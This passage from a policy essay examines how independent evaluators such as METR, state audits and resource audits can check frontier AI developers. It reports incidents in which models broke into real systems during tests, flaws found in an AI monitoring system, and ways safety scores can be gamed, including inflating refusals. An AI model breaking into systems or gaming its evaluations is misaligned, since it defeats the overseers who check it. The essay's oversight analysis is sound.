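METR's later work showed another difference between the public and private texts. The public report said AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version put the central estimate just below two and said this was more likely too high than too low, but that it seemed plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from one of the private report's main indicators that research had accelerated by a factor of 1.97.

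The public sentence was consistent with that figure, because 1.97 is less than two. But most readers would not guess from "not yet by a factor of 2" that the estimate was so close to two, or that the company was so unsure of it. The company could easily have published the estimate with its range. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

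METR had much better access for this second review. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that METR received Anthropic's internal data over about 11 weeks and interviewed employees. But the public saw less of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had negotiated the right to disclose this, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

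Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions. He said that the causes of the speedup were commercially sensitive and that revealing them could show others how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He also accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

That is a reasonable argument against publishing the evidence, but not against showing it to a second qualified reader. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and its staff partly disagreed about what it meant. A government office or another evaluator could read the same material in confidence and say whether it reached the same conclusion.

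### Three ways to check a developer

The table compares Illinois's audits, Anthropic's plan for outside evaluators to work inside the company, and an audit of safety spending modelled on financial audits. No AI law yet requires this kind of spending audit.

| | Who pays | Access | After a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois audit, from 2028 | The developer | Internal evidence of compliance; the practical limits are still untested | The state can probably seek a fine if the developer broke its framework |
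| Evaluators inside Anthropic | METR's donors; METR takes no fee | Similar to the company's own risk team, with some exclusions | The evaluators can publish it, but can't order a change |
| Audit of resource figures | The developer | Payroll, contracts, budgets and chip logs | The auditor refuses a clean opinion and the company corrects its figures |

An Illinois auditor will have to assess the role of the senior staff responsible for compliance. It can hardly do this from published documents, so it will probably need interviews and internal records. The audit's main advantage is that the developer can't cancel it after a bad year. Its main weakness may be that a developer with an undemanding framework will pass easily if the auditor only checks whether the developer followed that framework. An auditor who depends on the developer for next year's contract also has a reason to be lenient.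 The state could reduce this problem by choosing the auditor and charging the developer for the work.

Anthropic's commitment is voluntary. In September, Amodei pledged to give outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's, so that they could check the company's safety practices, report incidents and assess how it trains its models. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that six METR employees will get access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment team, but won't see user data, legal information or details of model architecture. Anthropic can't veto publication, but it can require redactions in limited, predefined categories. The evaluators must be independent, so they can't own shares in the company or receive funding from it.

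These terms are better than those of the October review, in which Anthropic held a veto, and those of a pilot at OpenAI in July and August. METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, each sent one researcher to the pilot. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators had no independent right to disclose that it had done so. OpenAI said it had since patched the vulnerabilities in its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes. Any such agreement should include a second visit, because evaluators are there to check claims like this one.

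Even preparing for an outside review can turn up problems. In a search of about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic had found three incidents in which its models broke into real systems during tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that in August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, the company discovered a set that the first search had missed. That set contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar or greater severity.

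In the same search, a first scan flagged 9.2 million of the transcripts, and Claude reviewed them. The six evaluators would need about 30 years to read the flagged transcripts, even if each read 200 every working day. They have to use software for most of this work, and if that software is the company's own model, they should first test it with planted cases.

Critics doubt that such a small team can check a frontier developer. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that the evaluators would spend most of their time just keeping up with the documents. He would still rather have the evaluators than not, and thinks their number should grow with the models' capabilities.

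In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the critic SE Gyges (2026) says that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of them. SE Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. METR accepts no payment, but AI companies have given it free use of their models, and Chan and Huamani report that it also uses them for its own research and engineering. This benefit is modest, but a company could take it away.

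The most serious criticism is that the evaluators lack authority. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. A bank supervisor works for the state, which can ultimately order the bank to act, while Anthropic can withdraw METR's access. SE Gyges is right that this makes METR a poor substitute for a regulator. It is a weaker reason to think the evaluators are useless, because they can publish what they find, and a company that expelled them after a critical report would have to explain why.

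An earlier case shows how much a critical review can achieve without legal force. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined Anthropic's February claim that the risk of its models automating research was very low. METR judged that the report did not adequately support this conclusion, which rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic planned changes to the report, and METR (2026) published its original review alongside an updated one, with an appendix on the differences. The criticism improved the report and left a public record of its flaws, but nothing obliged Anthropic to delay a model or collect better evidence.

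An audit of resource figures needs less technical judgement. Suppose an auditor picks 60 of Cedar's 300 full-time safety staff at random and compares their reported jobs with payroll records, team lists and recent work. If six of them do ordinary product work, the auditor can estimate that about 30 of the 300 are in the wrong category. Cedar then has to correct the figure, or the auditor states publicly that it is unreliable. The compute audit that Dean and Larsen proposed would work much the same way with chip logs.

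Such an audit can establish that 40 people do alignment research, but not that their research is good. If Cedar chose its own definition of safety work, the auditor could only confirm that Cedar had applied it consistently when counting. Checking engineering practice also requires a reviewer who can try to break the developer's safeguards, which few accountants can do.

### Four objections

Companies can comply with every rule and still not care much about safety. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in October 2026 and argued that people needed to look beyond specific rules or new laws and talk about culture. thezvi adds in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* that people determined to game a set of rules will always find a way.

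Robinson's view on this carries weight because he wrote the kind of document that disclosure laws require. But a regulator can choose questions that a careless company would find awkward. It could ask how many times in the past year a safety test had delayed a release, and how many objections from safety staff the leadership had overruled. If a company reported no delays over several years and many releases, the regulator would have good reason to look closer at whether its tests were for show, although its models might have passed them all.

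Companies also have an incentive to improve the published figure without improving safety. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that Anthropic has warned that existing evaluations can be easy to manipulate. For example, a chatbot that refuses to discuss suicide would score well on a test that counts refusals, but would fail to help the people who most need it. Anthropic recommends also measuring wrongful refusals, as Cedar's language table does.

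Pairing figures in this way makes them harder to game, because the easiest trick for improving one makes the other worse. A regulator or auditor can also keep some test prompts secret and replace them regularly. Neither safeguard prevents gaming entirely, but gaming a fixed test is harder than choosing the most flattering test every time, which a company can do if it has no duty to publish.

Legal liability can lead companies to put less in their reports. Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, complains that the company was the first to write a weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside its own safety policy, and that this framework has no binding provisions on internal deployment. Amodei defended having two documents as necessary for flexibility, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. A cautious lawyer would keep ambitious promises out of any framework that California can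 enforce and put them elsewhere.

The ambitious document is then easier to change. Anthropic's policy provides for a risk report every three to six months, but *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by thezvi, notes that the policy commits the company only to "work towards a practice of" getting comprehensive outside reviews published. A law can reduce this problem by requiring facts about the past year as well as promises about the next. Lawyers can make a promise vague far more easily than a figure such as the number of evaluators employed or the violation rate in Portuguese. For judgements that are hard to put into numbers, the exemption for good-faith statements should help, and a company can be franker in a confidential filing.

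Smaller firms have the strongest case for lighter duties. The highest estimate for testing 20 languages, $3 million, is 0.6% of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year, but 30% for one that takes in $10 million. A rule about languages could exempt companies below the state laws' $500 million revenue threshold.

A small firm can still disclose the choices it makes itself. Wang and colleagues recommend matching a company's commitments to its place in the supply chain. The maker of a homework app built on Cedar's model can't report how Cedar trained the model to refuse requests, and shouldn't have to test it in 20 languages. But it knows whether it wrote safety instructions for the chatbot and whether parents get any controls, and it could publish both facts in an afternoon.
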